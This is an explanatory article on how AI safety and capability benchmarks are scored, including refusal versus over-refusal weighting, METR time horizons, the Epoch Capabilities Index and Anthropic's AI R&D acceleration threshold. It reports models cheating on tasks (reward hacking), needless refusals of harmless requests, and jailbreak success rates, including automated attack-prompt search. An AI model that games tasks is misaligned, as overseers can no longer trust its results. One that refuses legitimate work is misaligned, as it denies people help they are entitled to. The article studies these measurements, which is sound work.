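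In the first results, listed in MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, four systems received a grade of Very Good, eight Good, two Fair, one Poor and none Excellent. The two Fair systems were Mistral models without output moderation, which checks responses before users see them. With moderation, both received a Good. The grade therefore describes the whole system, and a company that downloads the same model without the filter shouldn't rely on the grade it received with moderation.

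### Caution against usefulness

A chatbot that refuses every request has a violation rate of zero but is useless, so some tests also include harmless requests. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page describes a set of 450 prompts that mixes harmless questions that sound dangerous with similar ones that are unsafe. The lab lists XSTest as saturated, so it may no longer separate the leading models well.

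Once a suite measures both kinds of behaviour, someone has to decide how much each counts. Suppose model X refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 60% of harmless ones, while model Y refuses 90% and answers 95%. Their weighted means are as follows:

| Weight on refusals | Model X | Model Y | A model that refuses everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 79.5 | **92.5** | 50 |
| 80% | **91.2** | 91.0 | 80 |
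| 95% | **97.1** | 90.3 | 95 |

Y leads until refusals carry 79.5% of the weight, and X leads above that. Above about 90.5%, even the model that refuses everything beats Y.

As with any model chosen for known work, the weights should reflect how common each kind of request is and how much an error costs. If a system receives h harmful requests and b harmless ones that resemble them, and a harmful answer costs M and a needless refusal costs F, the weight on refusals should be

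hM / (hM + bF).

X is then the better choice if hM is more than 3.9 times bF. If the two kinds of request are equally common, a harmful answer has to be more than 3.9 times as bad as a needless refusal. If there are 20 harmless requests for every harmful one, the threshold rises to 78 times. A suite with equal numbers of each can give too much weight to refusing harmful requests when the service has few malicious users. A ratio far above 78 is easy to defend, though, if the harmful answer would help someone with a weapon of mass destruction.

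The formula also explains why a difference of nine percentage points in refusals can matter so much. Y answers 10% of harmful requests and X answers 1%, so Y gives ten times as many harmful answers.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), published on 1 December, introduced a Safety Index that combines both kinds of behaviour. It draws on five evaluations:

- FORTRESS-AA
- CyberSecEval-AA
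- Iris Safety-AA
- OR-Bench-AA
- AA-Safety-Adversarial, the company's own test of whether refusals hold up against common techniques for getting round them

The first four are based on public evaluations. The index takes a weighted mean of the refusal rate on harmful requests and the compliance rate on harmless requests of the same type, with more weight on refusals. Artificial Analysis justifies the extra weight on the grounds that the harms are severe, almost universally condemned and have no legitimate use. This is a good reason to make M large, but F isn't zero, because the harmless requests come from people with legitimate needs.

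The first version leaves out bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the right response is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, where it depends heavily on context. Leaving these areas out makes the scoring less open to dispute, but a high score is no evidence of safe behaviour in them. A company choosing a model to screen job applicants would need to test it separately for bias.

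Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models itself without safety filters, to simulate what a motivated attacker could do. Anyone who downloads an open model can leave the filters out, so this is the right test for misuse. It is less informative for a business that will use the same model with filters, as the Mistral grades show.

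The choice affects comparisons between open and closed models. Whitehead (2026) reports in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that open-weight models did worst on a tracker of how models behave as autonomous agents. Readers of such comparisons need to know whether both kinds of model ran with their usual safeguards.

### Publishing each hazard separately

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by a company that tests AI models for harmful behaviour, publishes separate results for each hazard. On its benchmarks for chemical and biological weapons, the score is the chance that one attempt gets past a model's safeguards. For reward hacking, which here means cheating to complete ordinary tasks, it is the share of runs in which an agent cheated. Lower is better on all three. The results for three models from November 2026 were:

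| Model | Chemical | Biological | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

The models rank in the same order in every column, so a reader who cares only about these three hazards doesn't need a combined score. If the rankings differed, the reader would have to decide which hazard matters more, but the separate columns would show the difference.

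The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, has a Risk Index that averages the results of six tests of high-risk behaviour and ranks models on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer, according to its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. One of the tests measures whether a model refuses questions about virology. Because the index is an average, good results on the other five tests can offset a poor result on that one.

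Even a score for a single hazard combines many results. Gray Swan's reward hacking figure is a mean over 25 scenarios. Gemini 4 Neon's 8.0% could mean that it cheats 8% of the time in every scenario, or that it always cheats in two and never in the other 23. A company whose work resembles one of those two scenarios would need to know which explanation is correct.

The figures for a single attempt also understate what a persistent attacker can achieve. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of getting past GPT-6.2 Astra's chemical safeguards after about 50 attempts, and past Gemini 4 Neon's after about 12.

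Attackers also differ in skill. Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people try to break models' safeguards. It lists 5.7 million attempts by 4,508 people, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. Only 1,179 of those people ever succeeded, but they had 157,308 successes in total, or about 133 each. The average success rate therefore doesn't describe the typical participant, who never succeeded, or the most skilled ones.

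### Rare failures among a billion requests

A model that fails once in a million requests will fail about a thousand times in a billion. A test of 10,000 requests would miss these failures 99% of the time. Testers would need about three million responses without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million.

Failure rates on safety tests don't translate directly into numbers of real failures, because testers write most of the prompts to provoke bad behaviour. In a billion requests, a violation rate of 0.1%, AILuminate's limit for an Excellent grade, would mean a million violations if every request were like the test prompts, but only 100 if one request in 10,000 were.

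Two models with the same average failure rate on ordinary requests can also present very different risks. Suppose one model has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on any given request, while the other always fails on one request in a million and never fails on the rest. Someone who finds a request that makes the second model fail can reuse it and share it, and it will work every time. The first model has no such request. For misuse, the requests most likely to cause a failure therefore matter more than the average.

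*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to estimate this risk from a much smaller test. Testers measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. Even if no query in the test triggers the behaviour, some will have a higher probability than others. The highest probability tends to rise predictably as the number of queries grows, so testers can extrapolate it to the much larger number they expect after release.

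For example, suppose the highest probability of the behaviour is one in a million among 1,000 queries and one in 10,000 among 10,000 queries. Its base-10 logarithm rises from −6 to −4, a third closer to zero. If each further tenfold increase in queries again brings the logarithm a third closer to zero, the riskiest of ten million queries will trigger the behaviour about 6.5% of the time. An average over the original test would not have revealed this risk.

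Jones and colleagues found that they could predict several kinds of bad behaviour, including help with dangerous chemicals, for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. The method works only if later queries resemble the test queries, and attackers can adapt so that they don't. Ghosh and colleagues describe a preliminary study by the company PRISM Eval, in which an automated search raised the effectiveness of attack prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. Techniques that worked against one system were often less effective against others, so a fixed set of attacks can also rank systems in the wrong order.

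### Safety scores and general ability

A safety average may rise only because newer models are more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *Safetywashing*, their term for presenting general progress in AI as progress in safety. They combined each model's results on capability benchmarks into one score, weighting the benchmarks to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. Many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with this score.

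Averaging safety tests can produce a score that correlates more strongly with general ability than any single test does. Suppose six safety tests each have a correlation of 0.5 with general ability and are otherwise unrelated. Their average has a correlation of 0.82 with general ability, because averaging partly cancels the variation unique to each test but keeps the variation they share. Averaging can also hide the effect of ability. If more capable models do better on three tests and worse on the other three, the average can have a correlation of zero even though ability affects every test. Developers should therefore report the correlation for each test as well as for the average.

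More capable models don't always get better safety grades. On AILuminate, Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, received a Very Good, while GPT-4o and the much larger Llama 3.1 405B received the lower grade of Good. These models date from 2024, and a few grades can't establish a general pattern. For current models, Artificial Analysis plots both its Safety Index and the refusal rate against its measure of intelligence.

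A weak model can also look safe because it doesn't understand the request. In a pilot test of models that read images, Ghosh and colleagues found that some open models avoided harmful answers because they misunderstood the request, not because they recognised the danger. Greater ability could make such a model less safe. Including harmless requests in the test helps expose this problem, because a model that doesn't understand harmful requests will often fail to answer harmless ones usefully too.

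A safety test can be useful even when its scores correlate strongly with ability. A more capable model may be better at recognising a disguised request for a weapon, which protects people whether or not the developer did any special safety work. A buyer can therefore use the safety score without adjusting it for ability. To check whether a new safety method caused an improvement, a developer should compare models of similar ability, ideally the same model with and without the method.

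## Building an index to track and forecast capability

To compare models of similar ability, developers need a measure that works for models released years apart. A capability index is meant to provide one by giving each model a single number estimated from many benchmarks. Forecasters extend the trend in those numbers to predict how good later models will be.

A plain average of benchmark scores is a poor basis for such a forecast, partly because benchmarks saturate. Suppose ability rises by the same amount every year and yearly scores on a benchmark are 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. The yearly gain shrinks from 23 points to 3, so steady progress looks like a slowdown. Replacing the saturated benchmark with a harder one lowers the average even though no model has got worse. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the Artificial Analysis index fell for this reason.

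Many scores are also missing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gathered 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible combinations. If each model's average uses only the scores it has, models that took easier tests will look better.

### Item response theory

Schools face the same difficulty when students sit different exams, and item response theory is the standard solution. It gives each model an ability θ, and gives each test item a difficulty b and a discrimination a. The probability that the model passes the item is

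P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty passes the item half the time. A model one unit above the difficulty passes 73% of the time if the item's discrimination, a, is 1, and 88% of the time if a is 2. An item with higher discrimination therefore separates models of similar ability more sharply.

A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce all the results. Models that took several tests link those tests together. Suppose an old test and a new one both have a discrimination of 1, and the old test's difficulty is set at 0. Model H scores 73% on the old test, so its ability is 1. It scores 12% on the new test, so that test's difficulty is 3. Suppose also that model F took only the old test and scored 88%, while model G took only the new one and scored 73%. F has the higher average, but its ability is 2 and G's is 4.

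Item response theory is still a weighted rule. If the items are pass-or-fail and their difficulties and discriminations are already known, the best-fitting ability is the one at which

a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ = a₁P₁ + … + aₙPₙ,

where x is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The right-hand side rises with ability, so the model with the larger left-hand side always ranks higher. Each item's weight is its discrimination.

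If three items have discriminations of 2, 1 and 0.5, a model that passes only the first has a weighted total of 2, and a model that passes only the other two has 1.5. The first model ranks higher, although its plain mean is 33% and the second model's is 67%. If all three difficulties are zero, the models' estimated abilities are 0.19 and −0.19.

When models take the same items, difficulty doesn't affect their ranking, because passing a hard item counts no more than passing an easy one with the same discrimination. Difficulty matters when models take different items, as F and G did. The Rasch model is the special case in which every item has the same discrimination, and it ranks models that took the same items in the same order as their plain means.

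High discrimination means a test's results agree closely with those on the rest of the suite. In a suite made up mostly of coding tests, another coding test will probably get a large weight and a biology test a small one. This weighting can be useful for forecasting, but it would be a bad choice for a danger threshold.

### How Epoch AI builds its index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, applies this method with each benchmark as one item and the benchmark score in place of a pass or fail. Epoch AI's *Overview* lists 41 benchmarks in the index. The steps, set out in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, are roughly as follows:

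1. Collect scores from Epoch AI's own tests, independent leaderboards and developers' reports.
2. Keep only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%. These models keep all their other scores too.
3. Estimate every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope (its discrimination) together, allowing some benchmarks to be noisier than others.
4. Rescale the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150, and publish a 90% interval for every other model.

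The slopes, which are estimated from the data rather than chosen, vary a lot. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and the abstract-reasoning test ARC-AGI have the same estimated difficulty, 145.4. But a model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, and only about 13 on ARC-AGI. If both were equally noisy, one ARC-AGI score near 50% would provide as much information about a model's capability as roughly seven WeirdML scores.

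Saturation can still be a problem because of the second step. A new model that scored above 90% on almost everything would have no ECI score until someone tested it on harder benchmarks. Old scores can also change when Epoch AI refits the whole index to new results, so a forecaster should use scores from a single version.

Missing scores can bias the index if developers publish only their best results. Epoch AI reduces this risk by running its own tests and using leaderboards that report every result, but it warns that developers can still tune models to particular benchmarks.

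A single score also doesn't show where a model is unusually strong or weak. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and often worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Epoch AI now publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. Its general index, the ECI, is compensatory, like a mean, so a model can have a moderate ECI and still be exceptionally good at hacking.

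### Time horizons and the choice of success rate

Readers can't tell from an ECI of 150 what a model can do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a more concrete unit, the time a skilled person takes to complete a task. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured this way, at which it succeeds at a stated rate. METR (2026) describes a suite of about 230 tasks, mostly in software, that take people from one second to more than 20 hours. Models typically attempt each task eight times.

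METR fits a curve to each model's results. The chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the 50% horizon and the slope β measures how fast success falls as tasks get longer. This is the formula from item response theory with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty, except that the slope belongs to the model and not to the task. The horizon for any other success rate q is h × (1/q − 1)^(1/β), so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

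The success rate can decide which model ranks higher, as it does for two invented models:

| | Model J | Model K |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 50% horizon | **10 hours** | 6 hours |
| 80% horizon | 1.0 hour | **1.5 hours** |
| Success on 30-minute tasks | 86% | **92%** |
| Success on 20-hour tasks | **40%** | 23% |

J has the longer horizon at success rates below about 68%, and K does above that. J suits someone who can check the work and discard failures, while K suits someone who needs short tasks done reliably.

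Real models have swapped places in the same way. In METR's estimates from late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer 50% horizon than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (4 hours 49 minutes against 2 hours 53 minutes) but a shorter 80% horizon (27 minutes against 32). The evidence for either order is weak, though, since the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

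METR cautions in a January 2026 note that the 80% horizon isn't an independent measurement. The curve has only two parameters, so it can't fit easy and hard tasks separately, and a model's 80% horizon can fall when it does better on very hard tasks.

The 50% horizon can also fall when a model improves. In March, METR recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours. A few failures on very easy tasks had made the original curve shallow, and a shallow curve stays above 50% up to longer task lengths. This is a serious defect in a measure of ability, which shouldn't fall when a model makes fewer mistakes.

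Giving every model the same slope fixes both problems. The 80% horizon is then the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model, so the ranking doesn't depend on which success rate is chosen. Models that attempt the same tasks also rank in the same order as they would by weighted average success, so extra successes can't lower a model's rank. When METR compared a range of curves on task families left out of the fit, the shared-slope curve predicted the results best. Differences in slope between models may therefore be mostly noise, and a forecaster should be cautious about a reversal in ranking that depends on them.

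A company that needs near-perfect reliability might prefer a 99% horizon, but METR says current test suites are too small to measure one. Measuring it would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If mistakes in the tests made 2% of the tasks impossible, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

### How far the horizons can be trusted

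A few tasks can change a horizon substantially. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet its 50% horizon was 59 minutes. The model had failed every task lasting two to four hours, and those failures lowered the whole curve. Opus 4.6's horizon falls from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes without the publicly available tasks, mainly because the model did very well on five of them. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks.

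The human times are uncertain too. When several people complete a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times. It estimates that arithmetic means would be about 25% higher. For some tasks, including most of the longest ones, METR has only an estimate of how long a person would take.

These problems affect the horizons much more than the rate of growth. If every task's human time rose by 25%, every horizon would rise by 25%, and their doubling time wouldn't change. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation tried. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people who did the tasks were unusually fast or slow. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

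An error that grows with task length would be worse, because it would also change the doubling time. For example, METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger engineers. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

The doubling time also depends on the period and the tasks. METR's January note gives a long-run doubling time of six to seven months. METR later updated the suite, adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones, and estimated progress was faster on the new version. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on that version, estimates that horizons are growing about tenfold a year (doubling every 3.6 months), compared with about threefold before 2024 (doubling every 7.6 months).

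### METR's November 2026 update

Most of METR's original tasks have answers that software can check, but much AI research work does not. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published on 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report METR's latest results on abilities relevant to AI research. They conclude that these abilities are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Their update includes robustness checks, diagnostics for the time horizons, and a newer index called the MCI, which has its own statistical model.

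The new suite has much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

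Even so, the newest models are improving at this kind of work. METR rated models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, whereas a year earlier models had been "clearly below the bar". Nobody knows how far apart these two grades are, so a forecaster can't use them to calculate a rate of improvement, such as a doubling time, and shouldn't assume that the doubling time for coding tasks also applies to judgement.

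### Acceleration on three measures out of four

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested whether progress had sped up on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML. It tried eight kinds of trend, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity on a fixed date. It fitted each trend to results up to a certain date and then used it to predict the following months, which is a much better test of a forecasting method than how well it fits the past.

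Three of the measures had accelerated. Two straight lines predicted these best, one for reasoning models and one for other models, with the line for reasoning models rising two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did almost as well, so the future shape of the trend is uncertain. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best, so a forecaster who followed only that measure would have seen no acceleration.

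WeirdML may differ because it gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent training has not focused on these conditions. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real acceleration could be hard to detect.

The other three measures aren't independent evidence of a general acceleration. They all concentrate on programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and developers can train models intensively. The ECI and time horizons also tend to rise together. Ho and colleagues found that scores on an early version of the index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon.

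### The "no good y-axis" objection

Epoch AI says the ECI scale is linear, so a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that neither the ECI nor time horizons can support this claim. A higher score is reasonable evidence that one model is better than another, but the size of the gap depends on the statistician's choice of curve. Lewis compares the ECI to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 is not inherently equal to the step from 130 to 145.

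The ECI formula itself shows the problem. It predicts a score from capability C, difficulty D and slope α. If we define u = e^C and v = e^D, the same formula becomes

score = u^α / (u^α + v^α).

Every predicted score stays the same, so no benchmark result could show whether C or u is the true measure of capability. But if C rises by one unit a year, u grows by a factor of 2.7 a year, so progress is linear in C and exponential in u. METR's curve has the second form, with h in place of u and t in place of v, which helps explain why the ECI appears to rise linearly while time horizons appear to grow exponentially.

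Treating time horizons as amounts of capability leads to odd conclusions. On METR's newer suite, Opus 4.5 has a 50% horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 has one of 719 minutes. Lewis points out that, on this reading, the step between these two versions would be a bigger advance than all earlier AI progress combined. On a logarithmic scale, the step is about 1.3 doublings.

Even equal numbers of doublings in time horizon may not be equal gains in capability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's results for 26 models and 228 tasks without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both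 are tenfold increases. Their fit predicted held-out results better than the straight-line fit on all 12 of their measures, with the biggest improvement for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

Lewis also suggests that the 2024 acceleration could come partly from the tests. Benchmarks released from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, and many of them test the kind of reasoning that new models are good at. METR's suite likewise combines a set of very short software actions with a set of longer tasks, and its trend bends close to where the two sets meet. The trend on WeirdML, a single benchmark with no such join, doesn't bend.

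That pattern fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, as Lewis accepts. Reasoning models appeared at about the same time as the new benchmarks, so a real improvement would produce a similar pattern. The ECI's slopes are also meant to correct for differences in how sharply benchmarks separate models, but the correction works only if every benchmark follows the same basic curve. Tracking models from before and after 2024 on one fixed set of tests would be the best way to tell the explanations apart, but few benchmarks cover such a wide range of ability.

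The objection matters most for claims about speed, such as Anthropic's threshold for a doubling in the pace of progress, which Cotra (2026) describes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

### What a forecaster can still conclude

Forecasts of test results don't need a true scale of capability. Anyone can check the prediction that by next June, a model will succeed on half of METR's 16-hour tasks, and it means the same whether the forecaster plots hours or their logarithm. Claims such as "next year's models will be twice as capable" can't be checked this way.

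The evidence of acceleration is useful in the same limited sense. On three of Epoch AI's four measures, a forecaster who extended the older, slower trend would have predicted recent results later than they occurred. That forecast would have been wrong whatever the right scale for capability is, so the faster trend is the better starting point for forecasts on those measures.

Constant errors in the horizons also matter less than their size suggests. If horizons double every four months, an error of a factor of 2.3 shifts the date at which models pass a given length by about five months. At that rate, horizons would grow from 12 hours to 167 hours, METR's figure for a month of human work, in about 15 months. A 10% longer doubling time would add about six weeks. But METR's original suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours, so most of that forecast depends on the trend continuing beyond the tasks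 used to establish it.

Small uncertainties in the growth rate produce large uncertainties in forecasts several years ahead. Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models were gaining 0.55 units of capability a year on their original scale, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. Converting this rate to time horizons gave a forecast of 17 weeks for October 2028, with a range from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The top of that range is more than 11 times the bottom, even though the calculation assumes that the trend stays linear and that the link between the two measures holds.

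## Using the growth of an index as a threshold

The growth rate of AI capabilities can support forecasts, but it can also serve as a safety threshold, as it does in Anthropic's policy. The policy treats fast enough progress as a sign that AI is speeding up AI research. Each new model could then arrive sooner, leaving people less time to assess its risks.

### Why Anthropic measures a rate

Anthropic's earlier safety case for its models depended on what they could do. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and cited a survey of how staff used the model. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and agreed with its conclusion, but found the evidence inadequate. The survey was small, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR also objected that AI could greatly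 speed up research long before it could do all of it.

Tests of individual tasks were also becoming less informative. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's next risk report, notes that the company's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated.

The policy that took effect in July 2026 includes a threshold called "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra, who works at METR, summarises its two conditions:

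1. Anthropic must observe or expect that overall capabilities are advancing at double the best pace sustained before AI made much of a contribution to AI research.
2. The speed-up must be "plausibly attributable to AI automating AI R&D", rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

Both conditions must hold, but the first requires only an expected doubling and the second only a plausible explanation.

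The main public measure of Anthropic's progress is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index with internal tests included. The size of a point on such an index is arbitrary. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* page explains that a slope means nothing by itself, but a change in slope indicates faster or slower progress. A threshold based on the ratio of two growth rates therefore makes more sense than a fixed rate such as 30 points a year.

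### What METR found at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published an outside estimate of this ratio. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to 2.5 full-time staff spent about eleven weeks at Anthropic, ending on 29 October. The team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free, mostly for data analysis.

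According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR had the unreleased models' benchmark scores and the dates when most Anthropic employees could first use them, but it didn't try the models itself. These dates put the unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones.

METR estimated that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic makes almost as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. Based on all its evidence, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a rate 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

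Outsiders can't check much of this judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers speed up. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

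### Which choices put the result above 2

METR's graph of AECI scores is public, so other people have refitted it. In dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a forum user tried several different trend lines, including some that allow for a sudden jump in capability when Anthropic developed its larger Mythos models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, compares METR's estimate with an earlier one from Anthropic that did not include the newest internal models. The results are:

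| Analysis | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 |
| 95% interval for that estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Without the newest internal models | about 1.7 |
| Jump at Mythos, then a new growth rate | 1.63 |
| Jump at Mythos, new growth rate ten weeks later | 1.69 |

None of the single estimates reaches 2. Only the upper parts of the two ranges do.

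The gap between 1.9 and 2 is smaller than the noise in the scores. According to dprkay, AECI has recently grown by about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15 and a threshold of about 31. Before rounding, growth is about 1.5 points a year below the threshold. METR's graph also includes two internal models that dprkay takes to be other versions of released ones, and the two versions in each pair differ by slightly more than that, 1.6 or 1.7 points.

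If we read METR's interval as a skewed probability distribution centred on 1.9, the true figure has about a 40% chance of being above 2. The formula for gates then implies that Anthropic should treat the threshold as crossed if a miss would be more than 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. But the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or the shape of the scale.

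The shape of the scale has the largest effect. To fit an index, a statistician has to assume how task difficulty is distributed, and this assumption affects how much progress a point represents at different levels. The ratio falls from 1.9 to 1.1 if a point gained since October 2025 represents only 58% as much progress as an earlier point, and rises to 2.9 if it represents 53% more. Brinsa reports that most of METR's alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so the benchmark results can't show which is right. This is an example of the "no good y-axis" objection, and here the choice of scale can determine whether a company has crossed its own safety threshold.

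The choice of models also matters, because a single jump can look like faster growth. Suppose an index has been gaining 15 points a year and then gains 29 in one year. Its growth rate may have nearly doubled, or it may have stayed the same while one unusually large model added 14 points at once. The first explanation predicts another 29 points the following year, and the second predicts 15.

Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could support the second explanation. The newer internal models make it much less plausible, because their scores kept rising quickly after the first Mythos model. In dprkay's fits, a jump explains part of the increase, but growth after the jump is still more than 1.6 times the earlier rate. dprkay thinks the rate is now about double the earlier one, but was closer to 1.5 times for much of 2026.

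Including every developer's models lowers the ratio to 1.4. METR gives two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains and make the 1.9 less reliable. Other developers may also tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make the 1.4 less reliable.

The policy's baseline could also lower the ratio. That baseline is the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, while METR compared recent growth with the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic had sustained a rate 10% above its average for that period, METR's ratio of 1.9 would fall to 1.73. METR warns that a slow stretch before late 2025 may have inflated its estimate.

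AECI also covers only some kinds of work. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's warning that the results may not reflect progress on broader, less well-defined tasks. The policy's threshold concerns overall capabilities, so a doubling on AECI alone would not fully establish that Anthropic had met the threshold.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

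METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, but it says this is substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause. Some of the speed-up may come from hiring. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much AI had contributed.

The 80% figure matters if only AI's share of the speed-up counts towards the threshold. With growth at 1.9 times the earlier rate, AI's share of the 0.9 increase is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised growth to 1.72 times the earlier rate. Total growth would have to reach 2.25 times the earlier rate for AI's share alone to double it. However, according to Cotra's summary, the policy requires only that AI plausibly explains the speed-up, and an estimate of 80% seems enough for that.

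Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures in informal polls in October, saying on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR gave these answers little weight. Brinsa points out that even if the answers were accurate, an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run, and ten quick experiments may produce nothing useful. But one researcher told METR that people now try far more ideas, including some they used to skip because they took a day or two to implement.

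A rival explanation is that Anthropic is going through a change that OpenAI went through earlier. After METR's report came out, nostalgebraist (2024) argued this in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread that began in 2024. The growth rate of the best ECI score roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. nostalgebraist looked at each company separately and found that the speed-up was mainly at OpenAI, with none at Anthropic. The growth rate of Anthropic's best score roughly doubled in late 2025.

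nostalgebraist sees only one doubling in the pace of improvement at each company, at different times. If AI assistance had doubled the pace again after reasoning models did, the best models should now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024. Anthropic's speed-up could therefore come from training reasoning models on a large scale, which OpenAI started earlier. AI coding agents were too weak in 2024 to have caused OpenAI's speed-up.

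This explanation could mean that Anthropic hasn't met the policy's second condition, since a new training method isn't the same as AI automating research. It could also help explain why the ratio falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers, because OpenAI's fast growth would already be part of the earlier trend.

METR's findings partly fit this account. It judged that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. Both judgements could be right if reasoning training started the speed-up and AI assistance later sustained it. The growth rate alone can't show this change of cause, because the line would stay straight. METR's judgement is stronger evidence than a graph of public scores because it had internal data on reinforcement learning, the type of training used for reasoning models. But METR can't show readers most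 of its evidence.

Future scores should help explain the speed-up. Growth should settle at the new rate if a single change in training caused it, but continue to accelerate if better models are increasingly speeding up research. Scores from a few more models won't be enough to tell, because small changes in slope are hard to measure.

### How Anthropic came to declare the threshold met

The public version of Anthropic's August risk report said AI had produced a significant speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, which was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought it was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic called it plausible that the overall factor was above 2.

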